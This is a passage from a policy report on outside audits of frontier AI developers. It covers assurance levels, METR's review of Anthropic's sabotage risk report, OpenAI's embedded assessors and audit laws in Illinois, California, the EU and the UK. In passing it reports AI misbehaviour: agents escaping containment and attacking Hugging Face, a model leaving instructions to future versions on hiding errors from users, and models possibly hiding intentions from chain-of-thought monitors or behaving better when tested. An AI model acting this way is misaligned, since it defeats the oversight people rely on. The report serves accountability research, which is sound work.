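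Brundage and colleagues give their cost estimates "with very high uncertainty" and without a breakdown. The estimates may also leave out much of the audited company's own expense. Homewood and colleagues point out that a review takes up the time of managers, engineers and lawyers, and that some of this cost is the same for companies of any size.

Brundage and colleagues reply that a choice of levels lets people match the expense to the risk, and that automation may reduce the price. They add that auditors may need more computing power as the stakes rise, which could cancel the saving. The imprecision of the cost estimate matters less for the biggest developers, which could afford an AAL-2 audit even at ten times the estimate. Brundage and colleagues concede that a small company might abandon a product rather than pay for an audit.

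Qualified people may be harder to find than money. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety evaluations of frontier AI. At the time, METR had somewhere between 21 and 50 staff and Apollo Research 15 to 20. An AAL-3 audit of one company would need many specialists and a lead auditor for several years. Brundage and colleagues think the field could audit most developers at the lower levels by drawing on academics and large professional firms, but not at the higher levels.

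Many of the people best qualified to audit AI developers own shares in the companies they would audit. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares directly in the company, but let other team members keep theirs if they disclose them. This is a sensible compromise for a specialist who spends a week on one technical question, but it would be much harder to defend if that specialist wrote most of the report.

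The proposed levels are less strict about fees than the evidence from Gujarat would justify. In other industries, auditors commonly treat a client as a threat to their independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of their income. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the limit may have to be higher in frontier AI because there are so few clients. They require payment from another source only at AAL-3 and above, so companies could continue to pay for their own audits at AAL-1 and AAL-2, the levels they are likely to see first.

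The paper recognises the risk in developers paying their own auditors and calls for progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. It discusses payment by insurers, industry levies and funds run by a regulator, but recommends none of them on the grounds that the evidence is too limited. Gujarat's system of paying auditors from a central fund and assigning them at random is at least worth a trial, which would cost least at AAL-1.

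### What levels 3 and 4 still need

Auditors at the higher levels must confirm that the company has left out nothing important. This is extremely difficult because small actions can have large consequences. For example, an engineer can switch off a safety feature in moments, and a thief could carry a model's weights out of the building on a USB stick.

One way to check for hidden models is to account for all the company's computing. If auditors know the total capacity of its chips and can match most of it to known projects, any hidden model can have used only the remaining capacity. This requires reliable evidence of how the company used its chips. Researchers are developing "proof of training", which would show that a particular model came from a declared training run.

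Companies will also want to protect their secrets while they provide this evidence. Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique, let a company prove a statement about its data without revealing the data, but they still take too much computing power to be practical at this scale. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tested a system in which neither the evaluator nor the developer sees the other's confidential material. So far it has worked only on small models not in commercial use.

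In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. They also thought there were "at least a few months" before AI systems could scheme well enough to undermine an audit. If that was right, auditors may need the stronger methods before those methods have been developed.

They propose starting pilots immediately with simpler methods. Companies could vet auditors as they vet their own staff, give them monitored laptops and divide the most sensitive information among several people. Auditors could also work inside the company permanently, as government supervisors do at the largest American banks and inspectors do at nuclear power plants. Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators is similar.

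Embedding auditors works well for AAL-3, because a person who attends meetings can notice things that never appear in a log. It cannot replace the missing technology at AAL-4, where the reader assumes that the company will try to deceive anyone it lets in. Long engagements also carry a risk, since audit teams reported fewer violations at supplier factories they had visited before. An embedded team would need regular staff changes, or a second team to repeat some of its checks.

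## Voluntary outside assessments at AI companies in 2025 and 2026

Since 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have let outsiders read unpublished risk reports and investigate a security incident. Most recently, they have let outsiders arrange to work inside the company. The developers chose these assessors and could have refused them. Several of the assessments fall short of an audit because they examine a model or a company's argument without checking whether the company follows its own rules.

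Outside testing of models began before 2025. OpenAI has let independent evaluators try early versions of its models since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 it arranged outside tests in areas such as deception, laboratory planning and cyberattacks. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 sets of model evaluations between March 2023 and September 2026. Developers cooperated with 12, and METR did the other three on its own, all on Chinese models.

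In August 2025, OpenAI used a different kind of outside assessment for gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download. Users can strip the safeguards from such models, so OpenAI trained versions of them to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, then asked outside experts to review its method. Reviewing a method takes much less work than repeating the experiments, but the reviewers depend on the company's measurements.

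### METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report

In the summer of 2025 Anthropic wrote a report on "sabotage risk", the risk that a model acting on its own contributes significantly to a later catastrophe, for example by planting hidden flaws in code or tampering with the data used to train its successors. Anthropic concluded that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) describes the exercise as practice for duties the company might later take on under its safety framework. Anthropic published the report with an internal review and an external one by METR.

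METR worked on its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) for about ten weeks, from 20 August to 28 October. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft of the internal review, samples of test data and internal evidence about the model's capabilities. METR could also question Anthropic's staff in a shared Slack channel and talk to Apollo Research about its tests of an early version of Opus 4.

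METR then asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that the company had not trained the model to hide a relevant capability and that nobody had seen the model deliberately underperform in tests. To check the answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers and let METR contact them and other employees privately. METR had completed only one interview by the time it published, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. A single interview is a weak check, but the method is good because employees who have not read the official answers cannot simply repeat them.

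One question from METR led Anthropic to correct its report. Models like Opus 4 write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers check it for problems. If training penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to leave them out and act on them anyway. Anthropic first indicated that this kind of training pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. The ICO's questions had a similar effect on some education-technology companies.

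### What METR disputed

METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low, but it recorded three significant disagreements with the argument.

Anthropic had claimed that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that a model might not need to put a simple bad intention into words, in which case its chain of thought would reveal little. METR also thought Anthropic was too confident that the model had not recognised its alignment tests (which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend) and behaved better as a result. Anthropic had also not explained how it judged the difficulty of some kinds of sabotage, mainly of safety research and training data.

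METR agreed anyway, partly because Opus 4 had limited capabilities. Relying on that was reasonable in 2025, but doing so becomes harder to justify as models become more capable.

METR graded 16 of Anthropic's claims on the rigour of the analysis, the adequacy of the evidence, and whether METR agreed. It agreed with 14 and mostly agreed with two, and found no problem serious enough to overturn the main conclusion. Unlike the ICO's ratings and the AI Assurance Levels, these grades measure how well a company supported an argument. A company with weak controls could still support its argument well if its models were not yet capable of much harm.

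Under a non-disclosure agreement with METR, Anthropic had the right to review METR's text before publication. METR understood that the review was meant to protect confidential information, and says Anthropic changed nothing. METR was also asked to comment on the redactions Anthropic had made to its own report, and found them justified on balance.

However, the published review does not list every problem METR found. An earlier draft of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the published version lists three and nine. METR disclosed the earlier totals in a footnote. Anthropic had fixed some of the problems before publication, which is a benefit of reviewing a company's draft, but the shorter list makes the company's first attempt look better than it was.

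METR could not directly verify some of the figures it received, including Anthropic's estimates of the computing power used for different models. It has acknowledged that it had to assume good faith on many points, and that its methods would not work if a developer deliberately tried to game the review. Brundage and colleagues expect the same weakness in any AAL-1 audit.

### The reviews of 2026

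METR (2026) changed how it handled drafts in March 2026, when it published separate reviews of two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, dated 11 February and 3 March, and listed how its reviews differed. Anthropic shared five passages that it had redacted from the public version and, according to METR, answered more than two dozen questions.

In May METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development. METR again published both an original and an updated review, and recommended the original because it covers the report as METR first received it (METR, 2026). With both versions, readers can tell what the company changed after criticism. The ICO's published summaries do not allow this comparison. Other auditors could also publish both versions with almost no extra work.

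METR also ran a pilot with several developers in February and March 2026 to assess risks from the developers' own use of AI. Under earlier agreements, METR had to submit certain evaluation reports to companies for approval. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies in the pilot had no right to approve the industry-level report. METR calls this a meaningful improvement but says it did not design the pilot to provide "robust accountability".

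### Six days at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in two METR employees and a third researcher to investigate. According to CNBC (2026), their August report described how the models escaped containment, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, and METR took no payment from OpenAI for the work.

The three researchers initially had two days on site and eventually had six, according to *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), a critical article in Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI. Six days is longer than the ICO plans to spend interviewing staff in an AI audit, but the researchers still had far too much material to read themselves. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, and warned in their report that the agents had significantly worse judgement and reliability than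 human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' analysis was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

Mother Jones fairly concludes that the investigation was hardly a complete study, and the investigators were open about this. But without them the public would have had only OpenAI's account of its own incident. The larger limitation is that investigating one failure cannot establish how well the company's other controls work.

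### Anthropic's pledge and its first assessor

On 12 September Amodei promised to give embedded evaluators access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams and to let them publish what they found. Krywko reports that the company could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly made a similar promise.

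The same month, Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first assessor. Anthropic would embed Faculty staff to test its safeguards and assess whether its models behave in line with human values. CNBC reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly because it is urgent, although the company thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Anthropic was also talking to METR and other non-profits, which planned to use their own money to pilot "elements" of embedded evaluation.

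This was quick action on a promise made in an essay. But Anthropic chose and pays the first assessor, a commercial firm, much as the Gujarat plants hired their own auditors. The arrangement with the non-profits would involve no payment, though the two sides had not yet agreed on it when CNBC reported in October.

### The four layers of the White House accord

The accord of 29 September put outside assessment into a wider system. President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page document, which the National Law Review summarises as four layers:

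1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical dangers and the possibility that models hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls and monitoring work as intended.
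4. An independent committee of the board oversees the reports of both the internal team and the outsiders, and makes sure that the company deals with the problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The accord is voluntary, though it states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

The order of the layers is sensible because internal staff can check controls every day, outsiders can check whether those staff are doing their job, and directors can overrule a manager who wants to launch regardless. Facebook's 2020 US privacy order also combined an outside assessor with an independent board committee.

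The third layer is the least developed. The accord has no rules on who qualifies as an auditor, what makes one independent, how to test the controls or whether anyone must publish the results. A company could therefore hire a firm it likes, agree on a narrow question, keep the answer private and still claim to have an external auditor. In the fourth layer, the committee must ensure that the company fixes problems, but the accord has no rules on what the committee should do if managers refuse.

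### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* and linked it to the accord. Apollo Research and METR already had a long record of testing models. Transluce is a non-profit lab that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire is a company that specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

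| Assessor | What it will examine | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, and two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model earns rewards for success) | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed run and access. A second assessment, of monitoring, awaits agreement on its scope |
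| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December, with no payment from OpenAI |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of what it learns |

The assessors can use some of the same internal resources as OpenAI's researchers. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes a list that includes source code, training data, monitoring systems and versions of models saved during training. Ordinary outside testers rarely see such material, and it should help assessors find problems that are not visible in a finished product.

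Apollo's remit is the closest to an audit because it will test four specific claims: that OpenAI's training did not encourage models to subvert human control, that demanding tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) likewise proposes that outsiders try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims. OpenAI's claims are worth testing because the company had already reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, during its training, began leaving instructions for future versions on how to hide errors from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

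Goodfire's work is closer to consulting than to auditing. Accountants require an audit to have a reader other than the audited company, but the main readers of Goodfire's work are OpenAI's own staff. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it gives customers and regulators little they can rely on.

The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four agreements covers whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. If OpenAI had promised that a safety committee would approve every release, all four teams could finish their work without learning whether the committee ever met. The agreements cover models, training and tests, the areas these organisations know best. Checking minutes and approvals requires different skills, and Homewood and colleagues propose pairing an evaluation organisation with an accounting firm to do it.

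### How close to an employee's access

Altman had promised "employee-like access". Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to that. It will see a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with selected tests, many transcripts and safety documents. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it.

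OpenAI also has some control over whom the assessors talk to. It will select the authorised employees Apollo can access, although Apollo can suggest others. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told the station that only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

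OpenAI responds that embedded assessments have no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It has reason to be cautious, since a careless assessor could leak trade secrets or help someone steal a model. The ICO also lets companies draw up the interview schedule in a consensual audit. But unlike OpenAI's assessors, the ICO can issue an assessment notice if it suspects that a company is hiding something.

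In October, METR proposed that assessors of unreleased models should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. METR proposed a broad survey of misbehaviour to OpenAI, but the agreed study covers only one training run. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that this scope is "less expansive" than METR's proposal. A narrow study can still be valuable, particularly if it covers the largest run, as long as nobody presents it as an assessment of the whole company.

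EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that Apollo considered its access too limited for a credible embedded assessment. It quotes Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, as saying that OpenAI treated the work as covering "one part of one model's training". Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a much broader scope, covering training, evaluations and internal use. The article does not explain whether OpenAI cut the scope or Meinke was describing only the first of two planned stages, so it is too soon to conclude that OpenAI broke the agreement.

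The pilots are also shorter than researchers recommend. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, calls for continuous assessment and detailed reports at least once a quarter. Six weeks may be enough to review a set of tests, but not to find out whether a company behaves the same way after the assessors leave. OpenAI and Transluce plan a longer assessment with broader access in early 2027.

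### Who controls what the public reads

Apollo and Transluce write their own conclusions, but OpenAI can ask them to redact confidential information, including evidence. Under Apollo's agreement, OpenAI cannot request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that redactions would be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". Much of the important information in an AI company is commercially sensitive, so a company can often give an honest reason for withholding an embarrassing detail.

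The assessors' best protection is the right to describe the limits of their work, which Apollo calls "meta-transparency". Transluce will publish what access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. It will also document its working conditions against AEF-1, a published standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. Such disclosure resembles an accountant's duty to qualify an opinion when evidence is missing. Readers of PwC's redacted assessment of Facebook had no such explanation of its limits.

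Apollo also cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule guards against rumours and misunderstandings, but it could also suppress information that only insiders know. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious gap because it exposes readers of the public report to what Brundage and colleagues call portfolio blindness. However, the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings, and Transluce can take disputes about access or redactions to that committee.

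### Money, size and familiarity

METR accepts no payment for its assessments, but developers give it access to models and free use of them. Transluce has similar terms for its pilot, in which OpenAI pays for computing and provides equipment and workspace. Refusing a fee removes one source of pressure, but the developer still decides whether to invite the assessor back, and an assessor without access to unreleased models can do much less of its work. The Gujarat experiment does not show that removing the fee alone would be enough.

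Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor who gives an unfavourable report might worry, "Is my business going to dry up?" So far METR has published disagreements with Anthropic and received further invitations, which is mildly encouraging. But METR's 2025 review agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion, so it did not test how the company would treat an assessor who rejected that conclusion.

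Donors have made METR less dependent on any one developer. In August it announced about $71 million in commitments over six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024. It still had fewer than 50 full-time staff in October, according to CNBC. Apollo's six-person team at OpenAI equals about a third of Apollo's January staff. These organisations would have to hire quickly to supply similar teams to all the other signatories of the accord.

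Embedding auditors in a company also threatens their independence. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician, says he has audited around 30 AI companies. He thinks auditors mainly need access to people, but warns that those who share an office and Friday drinks with staff will find it harder to criticise them. Both points are convincing, but they conflict. Short pilots make friendships less likely but leave less time to understand the company. Replacing some members of a long-term team each year would be a reasonable compromise.

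Working on site could affect the models' answers. According to Krywko, Transluce reported in August that models behave differently depending on who the user appears to be. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work at an AI lab. An evaluator who tests a model from inside the developer's systems may see slightly better behaviour than the public does, and would need to test it under other identities too.

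### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety. The company said they had broken its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed OpenAI had dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak had been the company's technical contact for two of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI disputed their account and said it remained committed to embedding external assessors.

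Both sides could be partly right. The employees may have broken a rule while trying to help the evaluators, and the rule may have been stricter than good oversight requires. Nobody outside the company can settle this without knowing what the employees shared and what instructions they had.

The dismissals may make other employees more cautious either way. Balesni said former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. He is a party to the dispute, but the fear is plausible, because an engineer who is unsure what the rules allow can stay safe by saying nothing. OpenAI could reduce that fear by publishing what staff may tell an assessor and promising not to punish anyone who follows those rules. Anthropic's open call for volunteers in 2025 was a better start, even though METR conducted only one interview.

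### Criteria, ratings, follow-ups and consequences

The terms published up to early December 2026 cover what assessors may see in much more detail than what happens if they find a problem. If Apollo concluded that OpenAI would fail to notice a model working against it, none of those terms would require the company to pause training or delay a release. A board committee could demand action under the accord's fourth layer, but it would have to decide for itself what to demand. In the table, "none announced" means only that the published terms contain no such provision, since a private contract may include more.

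| Engagement | Stated criteria | Rating | Scheduled follow-up | Consequence for failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report | Anthropic's own claims, judged on rigour and evidence | Yes, for each claim | None announced, though METR reviewed later reports | None announced |
| METR's 2026 reviews of Anthropic's risk reports | Anthropic's own claims | Written opinions | A further review if Anthropic's public version changed enough to affect METR's opinions | None announced |
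| Investigation of the Hugging Face incident | None, as the purpose was to establish what happened | None | None announced | None announced |
| Faculty at Anthropic | Only in general terms | None announced | None announced | None announced |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four claims about subversion | None announced | A second stage within the pilot | None announced |
| METR at OpenAI | None, as METR is searching for misbehaviour in one training run | None announced | A second assessment, if the two sides agree on its scope | None announced |
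| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's tests | None announced | About eight weeks in early 2027, intended but not final | None announced |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | None announced | None announced | None announced | None announced |

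## Laws that require audits of AI developers, and enforcement of voluntary promises

The voluntary assessments at Anthropic and OpenAI had no announced penalty for a bad result. Illinois will require large developers to have a yearly audit from 2028, and its attorney general will be able to seek penalties from those that break the law. California has written rules for AI auditors but does not require developers to hire one. The European Union can examine a model itself, while the UK relies on developers to agree to an examination.

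### Illinois requires a yearly audit

The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) passed the Illinois House by 110 to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. Illinois was the third state to regulate frontier AI in this way, after California and New York. It was the first to require developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

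The audit requirement applies to frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year. It starts on 1 January 2028, a year after the Act takes effect, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the Act closely follows the definitions in California's law, which defines a frontier model as one trained using more than 10^26 computing operations. A start-up with a frontier model but little revenue would be exempt from the audit, although it would still have to report critical safety incidents.

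Among law firms, DLA Piper (2026) describes the audit as covering AI models, while Levi and colleagues and Latham & Watkins describe it as covering the developer's compliance. The second description is probably more precise, because the Act's duties fall on the company. A large developer must publish a safety framework and update it every year. The framework must cover the company's cybersecurity, internal governance and use of outside evaluators, the risks from models it uses internally, and how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The company must also publish a report before releasing a new or substantially modified frontier model.

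Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind the law lists, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. Emotional dependence on chatbots, which Brundage and colleagues want auditors to consider, would not count even if it harmed thousands of people in separate incidents.

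Within that scope, the law requires companies to comply with the frameworks they publish, according to DLA Piper. If a company's framework states that a safety committee must approve every release, a release without approval would be a breach, and an auditor checking compliance should ask to see the committee's minutes. However, the company writes the framework and could drop the committee at the next yearly update.

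The developer also hires the auditor. Large platforms do the same under the EU's Digital Services Act, and X was able to replace an auditor that had criticised it. LegiScan's summary lists rules on auditors' access, their reports, how long to keep records and what to publish. It also lists a change to the state's freedom of information law that exempts some material connected with the Act. Outsiders should therefore see some account of each audit, but may not be able to request the evidence behind it.

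Only the attorney general can enforce the Act. According to Latham & Watkins, the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company just over the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit at their second level, AAL-2, would cost about $1 million or more, so a first penalty could cost less than a thorough audit. The penalty alone gives a large developer little reason to pay for more than a shallow audit, although the attorney general might find several violations at once and most companies would dislike the publicity.

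### Promises that California and New York already enforce

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, does not require an audit. DLA Piper finds the New York, California and Illinois laws very similar in scope and substance, except that Illinois requires an audit. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as the difference between disclosure and verification. California and New York require developers to publish what they do about risk, and Illinois also requires an outside auditor to check it.

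Disclosure laws can make voluntary promises binding. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to comply with their published frameworks. It also bans materially false or misleading statements about that compliance, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A California company that ignored its own safety committee could therefore face a penalty even without an audit law. Violations would be hard to detect, however, because the state would depend on whistleblowers, incident reports or the company's own admissions.

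### California makes audits optional

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills about AI auditors on 9 September 2026. The first, SB 813, creates a status called "independent verification organization", which the state's Government Operations Agency can give to auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency has until January 2028 to write the criteria. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the law does not require anyone to hire such an organisation or undergo an audit to develop or sell AI in the state.

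If someone sues a company over harm from an AI system, an audit under a standard identified through the new law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The company could use the audit to argue that it had been careful, but the court could still decide that it had not.

An early version of the bill would have let private bodies certify AI models (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). If the developer of a certified model was sued, the court would have presumed that it had taken reasonable care unless the person suing proved otherwise. Developers would have had a strong reason to get certified, and an equally strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier. Gujarat's plants had much less at stake when they chose their auditors. The final version gives companies less reason to have an audit, but a poor auditor can also do less damage.

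In a letter opposing the bill, the trade group Business Software Alliance (2026) argued that even this benefit could make audits compulsory in practice, because companies might buy them defensively if courts would take them into account. It wanted the law to state that nobody could use the absence of an audit to establish fault. The signed law states that it does not create liability solely because a company failed to follow a standard, but it has no equivalent sentence about a company that skipped the audit. The group's concern is reasonable, although a voluntary scheme may need some pressure of this kind to attract any customers.

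The letter also asks who decides that a standard has been "identified". The law requires the agency to convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, but it sets out no formal procedure for adopting a standard. Until the agency or a court settles this, a developer cannot be sure which audit would help it.

### The EU can examine a model itself

Cooley reasonably puts parts of the EU's AI Act among the laws that rely on disclosure, since the developer's routine duties work that way. The Act also gives the European Commission a power that no American state has taken. Under Article 92, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model when a company's documents are not enough to show whether it complies with the law, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Act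 places extra duties on developers of the most capable models, and presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

The Commission usually starts by demanding documents and information, and may hold a structured discussion with the company before it asks for access to the model. It can then require access through the model's programming interface or other technical means, including source code. It can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. If the evaluation raises serious and substantiated concerns about systemic risk, the Commission can require the company to reduce that risk, and can restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

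Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for refusing access for an evaluation. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of €300 million, about a hundred times the highest Illinois penalty for a single violation. The Commission has had these powers for only a few months, so it has little or no record of using them.

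This is the power to examine particular models when there is a reason, and the Act does not require yearly audits of every developer. The closest thing to a regular outside check is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply. Signatories to its safety and security chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models, as well as testing the models themselves. They can skip the outside testing if the model is similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be safe enough. They can also go ahead without it if they searched early and found no one qualified, provided they allow for the extra uncertainty.

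The second exception allows for the scarcity of qualified evaluators, but it also gives developers a reason to search half-heartedly. The Code suggests a public call open for 20 working days as an example of a proper search. Outside evaluators under this provision test models but do not have to check, for example, whether a safety committee met, so a developer could comply without having what accountants would call an audit.

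### Britain relies on agreement

The UK has no law that requires frontier AI developers to undergo a safety audit. Its AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models with the developers' agreement and cannot order a company to hand one over. The data protection regulator can compel an audit of an AI company by issuing an assessment notice, but only to check how the company handles personal data. British officials have no equivalent power to check whether a developer has ignored its own limits on cyberattack capabilities.

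### When a company breaks a voluntary promise

Breaking a voluntary promise can be illegal if the promise misled people. In the United States, the FTC enforces a general ban on deceptive business practices. It has to show that a company's claim or omission was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to their choices. It does not have to prove intent to deceive, and a literally true statement can still break the law. For example, a developer would risk FTC action if it advertised a "high assurance" audit when the auditors had concluded with high confidence that its controls were poor.

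The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the White House accord has some force because the companies made their commitments in public. The FTC could therefore punish a signatory that failed to keep them, including the commitment to an external auditor. On this view, the FTC can enforce self-regulation, and the government does not have to write detailed rules.

The FTC has used its power against specific claims about AI. In a 2024 complaint, it alleged that the facial recognition company IntelliVision lacked adequate evidence for its claim that its software was free of racial and gender bias. The company had also said it trained the software on millions of faces, but according to the FTC, it used images of about 100,000 people. Claims like these are fairly easy to test against a company's records.

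Compliance with the accord is much harder to test. Cato itself asks who would decide whether internal controls are "robust", the word the signatories used. The FTC could probably show that a company had no outside auditor, but it would struggle to show that a three-week audit with a narrow scope fell short of the accord, which sets no minimum standard.

A company can also withdraw a promise. Deception law can apply to a developer that claims to follow a policy it has abandoned, but it does not usually stop the developer from announcing a weaker policy. The Future of Life Institute found that several developers had rewritten their commitments to pause, which changed what anyone could hold them to in future.

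Enforcement is also slow. The FTC's first case against a company often ends in an order about its future conduct, and large penalties follow only if the company breaks that order. Facebook's penalty came almost seven years after its order. The threat of FTC penalties is therefore strongest for companies already under an order, but AI developers can sign the accord without being under one.

Cato also points out that a new developer that never signed the accord has broken no promise, although courts might eventually treat the accord's practices as the standard of care for the whole industry. It adds that the accord does not limit what the government may do to a company that falls short. Cato cites export controls involving Anthropic's models, and the company's dispute with the Pentagon, as evidence that officials could use other powers with little justification. A developer cannot tell from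 the accord whether a good audit would protect it from such actions.

State attorneys general can bring similar cases, because every state has its own law against deceptive practices. They do not need the FTC's permission, so one official may pursue a promise that another overlooks. Like the FTC, they have difficulty enforcing vaguely worded promises.

### Customers, insurers and government buyers

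A contract can make a voluntary promise enforceable by the customer. A hospital could refuse to buy a model unless the developer agrees to a yearly audit, shares the auditor's conclusion with the hospital and lets the hospital cancel if the developer does not fix serious problems. To enforce these terms, the hospital would not need to show that anyone had deceived the public. But only the parties to a contract can normally enforce it, and a small customer has little power to change a large developer's standard terms.

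Insurers can apply pressure earlier, by asking for an audit before they agree to cover a company. If the company lied about its safeguards to get the policy, the insurer may be able to refuse a claim. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a recent scheme that brings this arrangement closer for AI agents. It is offered jointly by AICPA, the American accountants' institute, and AIUC, a company that combines AI certification with insurance. The scheme pairs an established type of security report with technical tests of the agent, which auditors repeat every quarter. It is for businesses that sell agents. An insurer would find it much harder to price the catastrophic risks of a frontier model, because there are so few past losses.

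Government buyers have the strongest position because they can combine a large contract with the False Claims Act, which penalizes false claims for public money. The Department of Justice has used the act to enforce promises about computer security. In 2022 the rocket maker Aerojet Rocketdyne paid $9 million to settle allegations that it had misrepresented its compliance with cybersecurity requirements in federal contracts. A former employee had brought the case and received $2.61 million of the settlement. If agencies wrote audit conditions into AI contracts, an engineer who knew that a developer's safety committee never met would have a legal route and a financial incentive to report it.

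The powers differ a great deal in how far anyone has tried them:

| Power | Available from | Use so far |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois penalties connected with the yearly audit | January 2028 | Not yet possible |
| EU evaluations and fines for general-purpose models | August 2026 | Too new for a track record |
| FTC action against deceptive claims | Already, for decades | Facebook's privacy promises, IntelliVision's claims about bias |
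| False-claims cases over federal contracts | Already, for decades | Promises about cybersecurity, as in the Aerojet case |

Officials have so far used only general enforcement powers that do not mention AI audits. It is not yet clear whether they will use the powers written for AI.

### Who may call themselves an AI auditor

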